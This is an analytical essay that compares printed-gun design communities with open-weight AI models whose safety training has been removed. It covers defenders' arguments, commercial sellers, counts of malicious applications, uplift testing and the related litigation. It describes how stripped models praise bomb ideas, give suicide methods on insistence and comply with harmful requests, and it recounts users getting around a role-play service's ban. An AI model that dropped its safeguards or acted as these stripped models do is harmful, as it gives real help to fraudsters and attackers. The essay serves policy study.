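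Basra found the anonymous posts by starting with one in which Duygu gave his Twitter name, then matching his writing habits and the photographs he reused. In the posts Duygu, the son of Kurdish refugees, wrote abuse about Turks, Muslims and Jews, said he loved Hitler, and sometimes endorsed violence against women. In January 2021 he wished for a right-wing version of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group of the 1970s, and taunted other users for not daring to buy illegal guns. When one of them asked what he had done for the cause, he answered that he had "contributed big league," by which Basra thinks he probably meant the FGC-9.

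Duygu seems more likely to have held the opinions he posted than to have been posturing. He posted on 4chan's politics forum, where people trade slurs for amusement and where one study of 8.2 million posts found hateful terms in 12 percent of them. Basra nevertheless rejects posturing as an explanation, because the posts are consistent over several years and because Duygu also used a racial slur on a podcast under his public pseudonym. Basra found no sign that Duygu tried to carry out his threats, and a friend who knew him online and in person insisted that he never wanted to hurt anyone. Neither point shows that his opinions were insincere, since people can hold violent views without acting on them.

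The messages weaken Duygu's claim that his design was politically neutral. If Basra is right about the "big league" remark, Duygu hoped that people who wanted to kill politicians would use his gun. The messages don't refute the argument for a right to bear arms, because its merits don't depend on who makes it.

The movement still widely regarded him as a martyr two years after Basra published the messages, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate found. Members may not have read or believed the messages, or they may have cared more about the gun.

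Deterrence Dispensed has a rule against this sort of talk. In 2023, a leading member told the group's chat that members "must stay apolitical" and must not broadcast hatred of any race, religion or sexual minority. He said this was for the sake of the group's reputation, and that people could keep their own opinions. Duygu could therefore follow the rule and still post his hatred anonymously elsewhere.

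Moderators of gun forums regularly ban extremists, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, so the rule has some effect. But in March 2023 the member who managed Deterrence Dispensed's testing program advised a Twitter user whose profile picture was a Nazi flag on how to get started with printed guns. Basra cites this as one sign that extremists have exploited the group. An apolitical rule meant to protect a reputation gives members no particular reason to refuse to help an extremist when the conversation doesn't reflect on anyone else.

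### Copyright suits and rivalries

Gun designers who reject government control still try to control one another, sometimes with the government's help. Their disputes became public through a joke in which one designer named a magazine "The Everytown Mag," after the gun-control group, and another put the group's logo on a design. Everytown sued both designers for copyright infringement, along with the Gatalog and DEFCAD, which had published the files. The two sites were already rivals, but the defendants shared a lawyer. The Firearms Policy Coalition paid the lawyer at first, and DEFCAD did later. Basra reports that the defendants settled by agreeing to remove the infringing files from both sites.

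During the case, one of the designers hinted online that he had given the lawyer a random person's address as his own. Others in the community criticized him for possibly dragging a stranger into the lawsuit. The community had no formal body to judge such conduct, but a designer who depends on other volunteers to test his work has reason to care what they think of him.

The alliance didn't last. Gatalog supporters accused DEFCAD, which charges from $60 a year, of making money from other people's designs, collecting too much personal information and leaking it. Wilson denied collecting such data or having a breach. He accused one Gatalog director of copyrighting build documents and another of demanding money for the FGC-9 files, and posted a screenshot of a $2,500 payment. In September 2024 Matt Larosiere, a prominent Gatalog figure, sued Wilson and DEFCAD for copyright infringement. Wilson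 countersued members of the Gatalog, and by March 2026 the designers were claiming he could owe up to $37.5 billion, according to Reason.

Wilson objects that copyright registration amounts to registering gun files with the federal government, which he compares to registering guns before they are confiscated. He is more consistent on this point than his opponents. If a designer says that no state may restrict his files but then asks a federal court to stop someone else from posting them, he has accepted at least one kind of state control over gun files.

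These quarrels are mostly about credit, money and privacy, so they do little to protect outsiders. Even if the designers forced all their files off DEFCAD, anyone could still get them free from the Gatalog. But the quarrels show that members will enforce a norm they care about, even if it leads to a lawsuit, and that designers care a great deal about who gets credit.

### The case for stripped models

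The usual arguments for stripped models go back at least to May 2023, when Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, made most of them in a blog post, *Uncensored Models*. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, adding that his toaster and his knife do what he wants too. Hartford later created the family of stripped models that powers 30 percent of the applications 10a Labs identified.

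This argument is persuasive as a defense of altering a model at home, but it doesn't justify publishing the altered model, because publication affects what other people's computers will do. Hartford says users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a car or a lighter, but governments still license drivers and require child-resistant lighters.

Hartford also concedes more than his slogan suggests. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI* he said he had no objection to alignment, meaning training a model to follow certain values. He wanted the service provider to choose those values, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have a suitable model. But people who run a model at home are their own service provider, so no one else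 imposes the restrictions Hartford thinks sensible. When 404 Media's reporter asked one of his models about suicide, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, then described methods when the reporter insisted.

Calling refusal "censorship" stretches the word, since a refusal doesn't stop anyone from reading the same information elsewhere. Some refusals are silly, though. Plushcap's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* describes a 2023 comparison by the registry Ollama between an ordinary model and one stripped of its safeguards, using questions such as how to make spicy mayonnaise. The stripped model simply answered. Such examples are good evidence that a developer has trained refusal badly, but the developer can fix that with better training, and people with harmless questions don't need a model that will also help with fraud.

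The objection to corporate power is more serious. Hartford argues that American popular culture is only one culture, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own models. The developer of the automated tool for removing safeguards told NPR, in the report that WYSU republished, that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever.

It would be bad if a few companies set the limits of discussion for over a billion people, and that is a reason to have many models with different restrictions. Removing refusal altogether produces models with hardly any restrictions. Hartford answers that people who want to add their own values must start from a model without someone else's. This is reasonable for the people who do add them, but nobody seems to have counted how many do. Religions and political parties are also unlikely to want their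 models to help strangers with phishing.

Removing safeguards does little to reduce dependence on the big companies either, since volunteers still rely on those companies to train the models. A model without safeguards gives ordinary people more freedom to ask questions, which has some value, but it doesn't make them as powerful as a company with a data center.

Hartford reasonably complains that many models refuse to help novelists write scenes of rape, torture and murder. But a murder scene seldom needs working instructions, so a developer could permit the scene and still refuse the instructions. This compromise works less well for security researchers, who often need the same working attack that a criminal would. Companies could give vetted researchers a less restricted model, but then the companies would decide who counts as a researcher, and someone handling confidential data might be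 unable to send it to them.

Defenders also say that the information is available anyway. The tool's developer compared AI to a search engine, and Hartford wrote that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. Both points are fair when someone is looking up a single fact. But Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism center in Nebraska, told NPR he worries more about encouragement. He had seen models with their safeguards removed cheerfully praise a user's idea of making a bomb. Search engines don't respond this way, and the praise might be more dangerous than the chemical information if the user is isolated and angry.

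Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut his post and published the reply, which began with the risk of misuse. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he wrote that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was stronger "and, of course, correct."

### Venice.ai and other customers

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant that paid for the computing behind one of his projects. He told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the work and could decide only whether he should thank it publicly. The firm bought no share in the project, but a grant from one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors made the project look less like a fringe hobby.

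Venice.ai went further and commissioned Hartford to make a version of a Mistral model with its safeguards removed, according to 10a Labs. The company sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

10a Labs found the stripped model listed at 20 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words). Venice.ai also sells a model stripped with the automated tool.

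The commissioned model became the default for all Venice.ai's users, according to the producer's description in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*. People who had never looked for a stripped model could now get one by opening the service. The producer also tells businesses that closed providers change or withdraw models as they wish, which often breaks customers' software. That is a good reason to use open weights, but an unmodified open-weight model would solve the problem equally well. OpenRouter's catalog entry for the model, *Venice* (2025), says the model preserves "user control," a phrase more likely to reassure a business than a promise to answer anything.

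A respectable seller doesn't make the model safer. 10a Labs found 77 code projects that used either Venice.ai's service or the commissioned model. The projects included coding assistants and security tools, but also at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

The good reputation of open weights in general may also help these groups justify what they publish. Willison (2026) noted that almost every big name in AI had signed public letters on open weights in July 2026. Signing such a letter doesn't commit anyone to supporting the removal of safeguards, but a seller of models stripped of safeguards can easily make the two positions seem the same. Some politicians make the opposite mistake and treat these models as contraband. After seeing a demonstration in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said such software was available on "kind of the black market," but people download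 it from Hugging Face and GitHub.

### A detector and a would-be attacker

A researcher training a program to detect scam messages needs thousands of examples. Real ones may be scarce or private, and an ordinary model may refuse to write them, but a stripped model will write as many as she likes. Noam Schwartz, head of the security company Alice, told NPR that catching bad actors was a legitimate use of such models. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that one start-up already markets stripped models for producing artificial training data, at $20 a month.

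Other people who remove safeguards from models would accept her work, and most of the public probably would too, since scam messages that nobody sends do no harm. A law against her work would be hard to defend. But her purpose justifies her own use of the model much better than it justifies offering the model to everyone. A host could give the model only to people who explain why they need it, or she could remove the safeguards from a model herself and keep it private.

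A developer of a scam detector might argue that because scammers use public models, her detector will work best if she trains it on output from those models. That is a good reason for her to download a public model but a poor reason for anyone to have published it, since she needs that particular model only if scammers already have it.

The gun groups' rules did not keep out Jim Holmgren, a Swedish white nationalist who avoided removal from printed-gun forums by hiding his politics, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. He is apparently the same man whom police found with a trial version of the Urutau. Basra reports that Holmgren had got gun designs from Deterrence Dispensed and joined its online discussions before police arrested him in November 2021. The police believed he was planning an attack.

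By the members' own standard, the people who helped him may have done nothing wrong. They couldn't see him breaking any rule, and an ordinary member who answered a question about a printer can't fairly be blamed for not knowing what he intended. The public would probably judge the group more harshly than that member. An American gun shop may also sell to a murderer without knowing it, but it has to run a background check first. Deterrence Dispensed published designs for guns that people could make without a check, so it can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know who they were.

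A producer of models with their safeguards removed knows even less about who uses them. Holmgren had to talk to people, one of whom might have become suspicious. Someone who downloads a model from a public page doesn't have to talk to anyone, and the producer has no group to expel him from.

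## Diffusion from posted file to actual use

Diffusion is the spread of a design or model from publication to actual use. People who argue about it often mix up four quantities: how many files are available, how often people download them, how many people get a design or model working, and how much harm those people do. Holmgren, for example, had gun designs and people who answered his questions, but police arrested him before he shot anyone, so he belongs in a count of downloads but not of shootings.

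The numbers of posted designs and downloads are large for printed guns, but they are poor guides to how many guns are built or used. Everytown cites a 2023 study by Schaufelbühl and colleagues, who found more than 1,000 different designs in 2,100 places online, including Google Drive and GitHub. One popular site claims more than 15,000 downloads for a single semi-automatic pistol. Schaufelbühl's group later counted 186 police encounters with printed guns worldwide between mid-2014 and August 2023. They relied on media and police reports, so they surely missed many, but even ten times as many would be far fewer than the downloads of that one pistol. Most people who download a design evidently never build it, or build it without the police finding out.

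### Printed guns that police recover

The best figures on working guns come from Everytown's (2025) survey of American police departments, which covers 349,322 crime guns that police in 52 cities recovered between 2020 and 2024. In the 20 cities that tracked printed guns for all five years, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. That is a rise of 916 percent, which WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) rounded up to 1,000 percent.

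Printed guns are still a tiny share of recovered guns. The 52 cities together recovered about 70,000 guns a year, and the 325 printed guns are less than half a percent of that. The share in the 20 cities that tracked printed guns must be higher, since the 70,000 includes guns from the other cities. But even if those 20 cities accounted for only a third of all recoveries, the share would be about 1.4 percent. CBS News compares the roughly 300 printed guns with about 19,000 ghost guns, mostly built from kits, although the printed-gun count covers only 20 cities.

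Some of the growth may come from better detection. A printed gun can look like a toy, and an officer who has never seen one may not record it as printed. But total recoveries of crime guns fell during the same period, so the growth doesn't reflect an overall increase in seizures. Training officers to recognize printed guns also probably doesn't explain a tenfold rise by itself.

In New York City, police recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun-control group, told WYSU that printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. People there have the most to gain from printing one, but New York's police may also look for printed guns harder than most, because Manhattan's district attorney has campaigned against them.

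The word "recovered" is also ambiguous. Bearing Arms' *Gun Bans Aren't Enough for Everytown, Giffords* (2025) objects that tracing data from the ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms, doesn't distinguish between guns recovered at murder scenes and guns that somebody merely found. Everytown got its city counts from police departments, not the ATF, but the objection probably applies to those counts too, so a gun that police found in a drawer may count the same as one that killed somebody.

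One raid can also distort a count of guns. In 2024 police in New York State recovered over 100 printed guns from Peter Celentano, an administrator of a large gun-design site. A raid like that in one of the 20 cities would have added almost a third to the year's total, even though the guns all came from one person.

### Arrests, plots and shootings

Case-by-case collections give a better idea of what people did with their guns. Between January 2017 and June 1, 2024, right-wing extremists in 18 countries were involved in at least 35 known incidents with printed guns or their files, including one in 2017 and 11 in 2023. Police or the press described a violent plot in 19 of the 35. In 12, about a third, the people had only the files. Britain had nine incidents, the most of any country, perhaps partly because its prosecutors can treat the files themselves as terrorist material.

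In the other 23 incidents, people tried to make or buy a printed gun, and in at least six of those they already had ordinary firearms. Some extremists seem to want a printed gun for its symbolism, and a few make them to sell.

RSIS examined 20 far-right printed-gun cases up to March 2024 and found only one in which the perpetrator had fired his gun. In 2019, Stephan Balliet failed to get into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. His homemade guns were mostly metal and wood with some printed parts, and a malfunction reduced the number of casualties. The attack is therefore weak evidence that printing makes terrorists more dangerous, though later plotters have kept copies of his manifesto. RSIS suggests that good police work stopped the other 19, but some might also have given up or never got a gun to work.

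*Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (Dass, 2025) counts at least 80 cases between 2018 and August 2025 that involved people aged 24 or younger. Of these, 43 were in the United States and 13 in Britain. Only three of the people were under 15. Nineteen cases had links to terrorism, nearly all of it far-right. Somebody fired a gun in only eight cases, usually by accident or without planning to.

The share of printed guns that get fired could be higher or lower than one in ten, because Dass relies mainly on news reports. These miss teenagers who print a gun and never get caught, as well as shootings in which nobody notices that the gun was printed. The trend is hard to judge for the same reason. Dass's database grew from 165 cases of all ages in March 2024 to 325 in August 2025, but some of that growth may have come from journalists becoming interested in the subject.

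Some of the young people were selling guns to others. In Utica, New York, a 14-year-old allegedly fired a printed gun and hit a house and a car, and police then found a 16-year-old making guns for sale nearby. People who buy from a local seller don't need a printer or a manual, so access to printed guns is no longer limited to those who can build them.

Printing may do more harm through conversion devices, which make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, than through whole guns. In 2024, 28 cities recovered over 1,100 conversion devices for Glock pistols. Dass describes several shootings by teenagers who had conversion devices, including the killing of a New Jersey police officer in March 2025, but doesn't say whether the devices were printed. Steven Carrillo bought a printed device online and later killed two officers in California in 2020. Everytown reports that he had converted his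 rifle, but the court records don't establish whether he used the printed device to do it.

### Myanmar and the killing of Brian Thompson

The largest known use of printed guns in fighting is in Myanmar. Rebels there adopted the FGC-9 because it was cheap and they could make it themselves, and RSIS attributes much of its Asian case count to them. A rebel group can use such a gun more easily than a lone hobbyist because its members can share a workshop and teach each other, and they will accept an unreliable gun if the alternative is no gun. Chechen fighters used homemade submachine guns to capture better guns long before anyone owned a home 3D printer, and printing made that practice easier. The Myanmar case proves that the design works in a war, but nobody has reliably counted the printed guns there or the battles they affected, so their importance is unknown.

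The best-known crime involving a printed gun is the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. It made printed guns famous, but it is a single case. Everytown describes the weapon as a homemade gun with a printed frame and silencer. If the remaining parts came from a factory, as is usual in the United States, the gun was a parts-kit completion, not a design like the FGC-9.

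It is also unclear how much printing helped the killer, since most American adults can legally buy a pistol. Printing the frame avoids a background check and a serial number, and printing a silencer avoids asking the ATF for approval. This secrecy matters to someone planning a murder, but it doesn't make the gun deadlier. In Myanmar, by contrast, someone without a printed gun might have had no gun at all.

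The publicity from the Thompson killing may matter more than the weapon. RSIS suggests that jihadists have ignored printed guns partly because no jihadist has used one successfully, and terrorists tend to copy attacks that worked. The killing gave people outside the far right a famous example. According to CBS News, some members of the printed-gun community now treat Luigi Mangione, the man accused of the killing, as a folk hero.

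### Why use took so long

Defense Distributed published the Liberator in 2013, but police in those 20 American cities recovered only 32 printed guns in 2020. The most obvious reason for the delay is that the early guns were bad. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that people began sharing many more designs in 2019, with a surge in 2021 and 2022, and that the newer designs were mostly of the more reliable kinds. Printers improved over the same years.

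A better design is a more convincing explanation for the rise than the pandemic. The FGC-9 came out in March 2020, and at least 15 of the 23 extremist attempts to make or buy a printed gun involved it or one of its variants. RSIS adds that the pandemic may have contributed, since people stuck at home spent more time in online groups. The timing fits, but the effect of a temporary cause should have faded, and there were more right-wing incidents in 2023 than in either 2021 or 2022.

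Price gave Europeans a reason to print guns but can't explain the timing. RSIS puts the cost of a black-market gun in Europe at about £5,000, compared with a few hundred pounds at most for a printed one, but black-market guns were presumably expensive in 2013 as well. Americans had less reason to print guns while they could easily order kits. The 2022 rules on kits probably pushed some of them toward printing, but came too late to explain why extremist cases began rising in 2020.

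The work of making a printed gun still deters people. RSIS warns that it takes considerable time and skill. In March 2025 a 17-year-old in Singapore was planning attacks on mosques, and an American gun maker suggested that he print a gun. According to Dass, he decided against it because of the cost and technical problems, although he presumably could have found the files.

A stripped model needs no workshop, so there is little reason to expect another seven-year wait. But the first stripped models, like the Liberator, weren't very good at anything dangerous. Volunteers had to improve the printed guns themselves, whereas AI companies improve the models each time they release better weights, and everyone who strips models benefits at once. A long quiet period with weak models is therefore little reassurance about stronger ones.

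### Applications built on stripped models

The closest equivalent to a count of recovered guns is a count of programs that use these models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 such programs on GitHub and classified 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. It applied this label to programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and to content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators. As with its count of models, 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier whose results were not checked.

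An application's presence on GitHub doesn't show that anyone uses it. Users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the applications averaged about seven stars. Just 109 of them, all built on one producer's models, held more than a third of the stars. Most of the rest probably have very few users. However, 110 projects mention Telegram, a messaging service where a program can run as a chatbot, and one such bot could serve thousands of people who don't use GitHub.

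Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, which 10a Labs links to improvements in the Ollama registry. The applications' instructions support this explanation, since 43 percent mention Ollama and only 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The surge in new models can't have started the faster growth, because the automated stripping tool came out several months later.

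That is good evidence that convenience matters, but it doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth. AI programming assistants also improved in 2025, and people may have been writing more AI applications of every kind. 10a Labs didn't compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Still, printed guns followed a similar course, in which files existed for years and use grew after somebody made the process easier.

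*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a much smaller malicious share than 10a Labs' 25 percent. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub projects and identified 229 that used stripped models or others without safeguards. They judged only 14 of the 229 malicious, or 6 percent, and all 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. At that rate, 10a Labs would have found about 100 malicious applications instead of 411. Its figure may be higher partly because its search was later and wider, but the definitions also differ, and a classifier reading project descriptions may label projects malicious more readily than a person would. The 25 percent is probably best treated as an upper estimate of the malicious share on GitHub.

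### Paid services and criminal forums

The same researchers looked for websites that sell access to these models. They started with 853 AI services advertised as uncensored and identified the underlying model for 65 of them, partly by examining network traffic. Of those, 52 used at least one open model without safeguards. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

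*Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts sexual role-play as a malicious service, which seems too broad because much of it is fiction for adults. But the category also includes some of the worst material in the study. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and had reportedly received prompts involving child sexual abuse. After it banned such prompts, some users got around the ban by having an adult character play a child. The service had also renamed two models stripped of their safeguards, apparently to hide their origin.

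The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found only 32 that involved models without safeguards. About 20 of these promoted finished applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for commercial criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. The number of posts is a poor measure of use, though, because many people can follow one good set of instructions.

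WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an ordinary model from 2021. Like the study's most downloaded model, GPT-J had no refusal training to remove, and models of this kind badly distort the download figures. The study's 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Seven general-purpose models, three from Mistral and four from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family, account for about 73 million of those, or 40 percent. People download such models for ordinary work, and a program can download the same model many times, so the total is almost useless as an estimate of how many people want a model that won't refuse.

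### How much a stripped model helps

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what ordinary sources already provide, and none of these counts measures it. Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, tried to measure this in a pilot study in July 2026. It used automated web searches to gather what a competent person could find on each subject in a similar amount of time, then graded how much further the model's answer went. For requests about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, accuracy also counted, because an answer that sounds confident but is wrong gives no uplift.

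The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen models went further than public sources in at least one answer about explosives or the other special weapons, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. The two stripped models among the 27 complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

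The last two figures measure only compliance. A fair test of stripping would compare the uplift from a model before and after stripping. The pilot's other results suggest that the compliance gap is smaller than it looks. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42 percent when he claimed to be a researcher. A terrorist could make the same claim, so 42 percent is the more realistic starting point. From there, stripping a model would slightly more than double its compliance. The pilot also allowed only one question and one answer. A real user would rephrase a refused request and try again, which would narrow the gap further.

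Stripping a model's safeguards probably matters most where those safeguards work best. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. A plotter who wants help with those tasks hardly needs a stripped model. Something similar may be true of hacking, since British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks on software, even in the version its developer ran.

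Some terrorism researchers argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have always preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. The record of printed guns supports this view. Jihadists mostly stuck with explosives, knives and vehicles, and the Singaporean teenager gave up on printing when it looked difficult.

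The usual reply is that terrorists' preference for cheap, simple and adaptable tools is a reason to worry more, because a model with its safeguards removed is all three. This is convincing for small models but less so for the most capable ones, which need machines that few terrorists own, unless somebody offers them as a hosted service. Defenders of the benchmark also point out that a model can correct a mistake, suggest a better target or keep a hesitant person going, and that these small contributions may add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, but a test made of single questions can't show whether it happens.

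The skeptics' distinction between greater efficiency and new ability also matters less for ordinary crime. An attacker who plans faster may still fail to build a bomb, but a scammer who writes letters ten times as fast can approach ten times as many victims. Models stripped of their safeguards could therefore do a lot of harm through fraud without giving anyone a new ability.

### What nobody can see

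By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, and some of the attackers would presumably have killed people without it. The totals also don't show whether any of the tools was a model with its safeguards removed. The closest to a known case seems to be a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, but that claim doesn't establish that there was a plot.

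There is no good public evidence that a model with its safeguards removed has contributed to a terrorist attack. But there might be none even if this had happened several times, because police can request records from a chatbot company, but no provider has records of a model that someone runs at home.

The effect on the evidence could be large. Suppose stripped models were involved in 30 percent of AI-assisted plots, but police were only a tenth as likely to discover the AI's role in those plots as in the others. Stripped models would appear in about 4 percent of known cases (0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7)), and a list of 30 known cases would have a 28 percent chance of including no stripped models. Both starting figures are invented, but the example shows how little anyone can conclude from an absence of known cases.

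Police can sometimes detect local use, because they may find the model file, and perhaps saved conversations, on a suspect's seized computer. But they would have to recognize the file and think it worth recording, and police who arrest a fraudster for other reasons may not look. Police had the same problem with printed guns. Twenty-eight of the cities in Everytown's survey now count them, but in December 2021, more than eight years after the Liberator, the Justice Department's inspector general was still asking the ATF to track them better.

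## Deterrence by prosecution, lawsuits and bans on files

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by threatening to punish them for it. Prison also incapacitates a convicted person, which stops them from repeating the act while inside, even if nobody else is deterred. An arrest can have both effects, so a drop in gun-making after a raid wouldn't show which was responsible.

In the simplest economic account, people break the law if the benefit they expect is greater than the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. A gun designer who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $25,000 penalty faces an expected cost of $25. If the chance rises to one in ten, the expected cost is $2,500. Few people calculate this, but criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

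That chance depends on what a person does. Someone who makes a gun can work unseen at home, though the gun is evidence if police find it. Someone who sells guns has to deal with strangers, any of whom may be an undercover officer, and because he usually wants money, a fine takes away his reason for selling. Someone who only publishes files does so where police can see them, but he may be pseudonymous or abroad, and in much of the United States he may have broken no law. If he publishes for a political cause, a trial could bring him the attention he wants.

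### Arrests of makers and sellers

A British court jailed three people in one printed-gun case for a combined 37 years. It is hard to tell whether the sentences deterred anyone else, because people who consider printing a gun and decide against it leave no record.

New York police arrested Peter Celentano, who helped run Deterrence Dispensed, and recovered over 100 printed guns from him in 2024. Prosecutors could charge him over the guns, so they hardly needed a law about files. The network kept publishing without him, and its successor, the Gatalog, was still offering more than 150 designs when California sued it in February 2026.

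Federal agents also seized the chat records of a printed-gun group on Discord. Investigators can use such records to get from one member to many others, which raises everyone's chance of getting caught. Lawful hobbyists may be the most likely to leave after a seizure, since they have the least reason to put up with police attention.

Brazil's Operation Shadowgun targeted 30 suspects in 12 states on March 12, 2026. War on the Rocks reports that Rio de Janeiro's police and prosecutors led the operation, with 36 search warrants and five arrest warrants, and that it began with information exchanged with US Homeland Security Investigations. SENASP (2026), the public security secretariat in Brazil's justice ministry, described the target as a criminal organization that developed, made and sold printed guns, including rifles, so the case is a poor guide to how Brazil would treat someone who only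 published designs. Officials said they had dismantled the group. They may plausibly have stopped its workshops and sales, which need people and machines, but copies of its designs could still exist after any arrests.

### California's suit against the Gatalog

California has sued the publishers themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought jointly with San Francisco's city attorney, names the Gatalog's foundation, a related company called CTRLPew, and three men: Alexander Holladay, Matthew Larosiere and John Elik, whom the state identifies as Ivan the Troll.

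The suit is civil, so it can't send anyone to prison. Since 2023, California has prohibited the distribution of gun-printing code to people without a manufacturing license. Since January 1, 2026, it has also prohibited "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly" promoting or facilitating unlicensed gun-making. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The maximum would be about $3.75 million if a court counted each of the 150 designs once, and could be far higher if it counted every download.

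State investigators downloaded a design on a computer in San Francisco and used it to build a working Glock-style handgun in about eight and a half hours. This is good evidence that the files work and that Californians can get them, but weaker evidence of how well a teenager with little patience would do.

Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reports that California sued on a Friday and that CTRLPew, a defendant, filed its own suit the next Wednesday. In CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida federal court in May, Holladay says he has completely stopped publishing new gun-related works because of California's campaign. Another plaintiff, Jonathan Adams, owns a printed gun whose grip has broken off three times. Holladay has designed a reinforced version but says he is afraid to release it.

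If this is true, the lawsuit has interrupted the kind of repair and improvement that made printed guns reliable. But Holladay has a reason to emphasize the interruption, since his case depends on convincing the court that California has injured him. He could also be publishing under another name, although that would be reckless while he is telling a federal judge that he isn't.

In May, AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reported that the Gatalog still made its designs freely available through Odysee, a site for sharing videos and files. Three months of litigation had apparently stopped one designer's new releases but had not removed the existing archive. By then California had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial, and had told the court it might need internet companies to help enforce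 it. The state has since sued a maker of printing material as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker*.

Holladay and his co-plaintiffs object that California is punishing Floridians for what they posted in Florida, in some cases years before the laws took effect. California replies that the defendants aimed files and merchandise at Californians and took donations from them. If California wins, the strictest state could in practice set the rules for every American publisher who doesn't block its residents. Blocking them is burdensome but possible, since Defense Distributed already screens its customers by location.

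### From the 2018 settlement to the New Jersey ruling

The publishers' main defense in American courts is that computer code is speech. The argument comes from disputes over encryption and copy protection, in which three federal appeals courts accepted some version of it:

- In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that a professor's encryption source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expressive. It later withdrew the opinion.
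- In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate.
- In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated code for unlocking DVDs as speech between programmers but upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the code did.

Defense Distributed made the same argument against the State Department. JD Supra's *Defense Distributed v Platkin* explains that in a 2018 settlement the department agreed to revise its list of controlled munitions so that the company could distribute its design files. Several states challenged the settlement, and SCVNews reports that Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked publication, finding that the government had possibly violated federal law by permitting it. The settlement was only an agreement between two parties, and no court had ruled on whether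 gun code is speech, although campaigners have treated the settlement as proof that it is. The states were still free to pass their own laws.

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, and in November the state legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the company took the files off its website by July 31 and mailed them to customers on memory cards and USB drives from August to November. It resumed online distribution in 2020, with a screening system that excludes unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

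The company also challenged the law, and on February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against it. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but that a court may not assume it does. The amendment does not cover code that only makes a machine do something and has no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music always expresses something, whereas code can run a machine without communicating any idea. She also noted that the right to free speech does not protect robbing a bank, even as a way to teach bank robbery.

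A court therefore has to ask what kind of code is at issue, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because it hardly addressed these questions in its complaint. It listed file types and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, and it declined when the lower court offered it a chance to add details.

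Interpretations of the ruling differ widely. The judges never decided whether the Liberator files are speech, so Everytown Law, which filed a brief on New Jersey's side, went too far when it announced that the court had found no constitutional barrier to regulating the distribution of gun-printing files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is a little too optimistic in claiming that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, since publishers must now prove something that *Junger* would have let them assume. Von Sohsten's history of the litigation calls the decision both a new test and a new obstacle, which seems about right.

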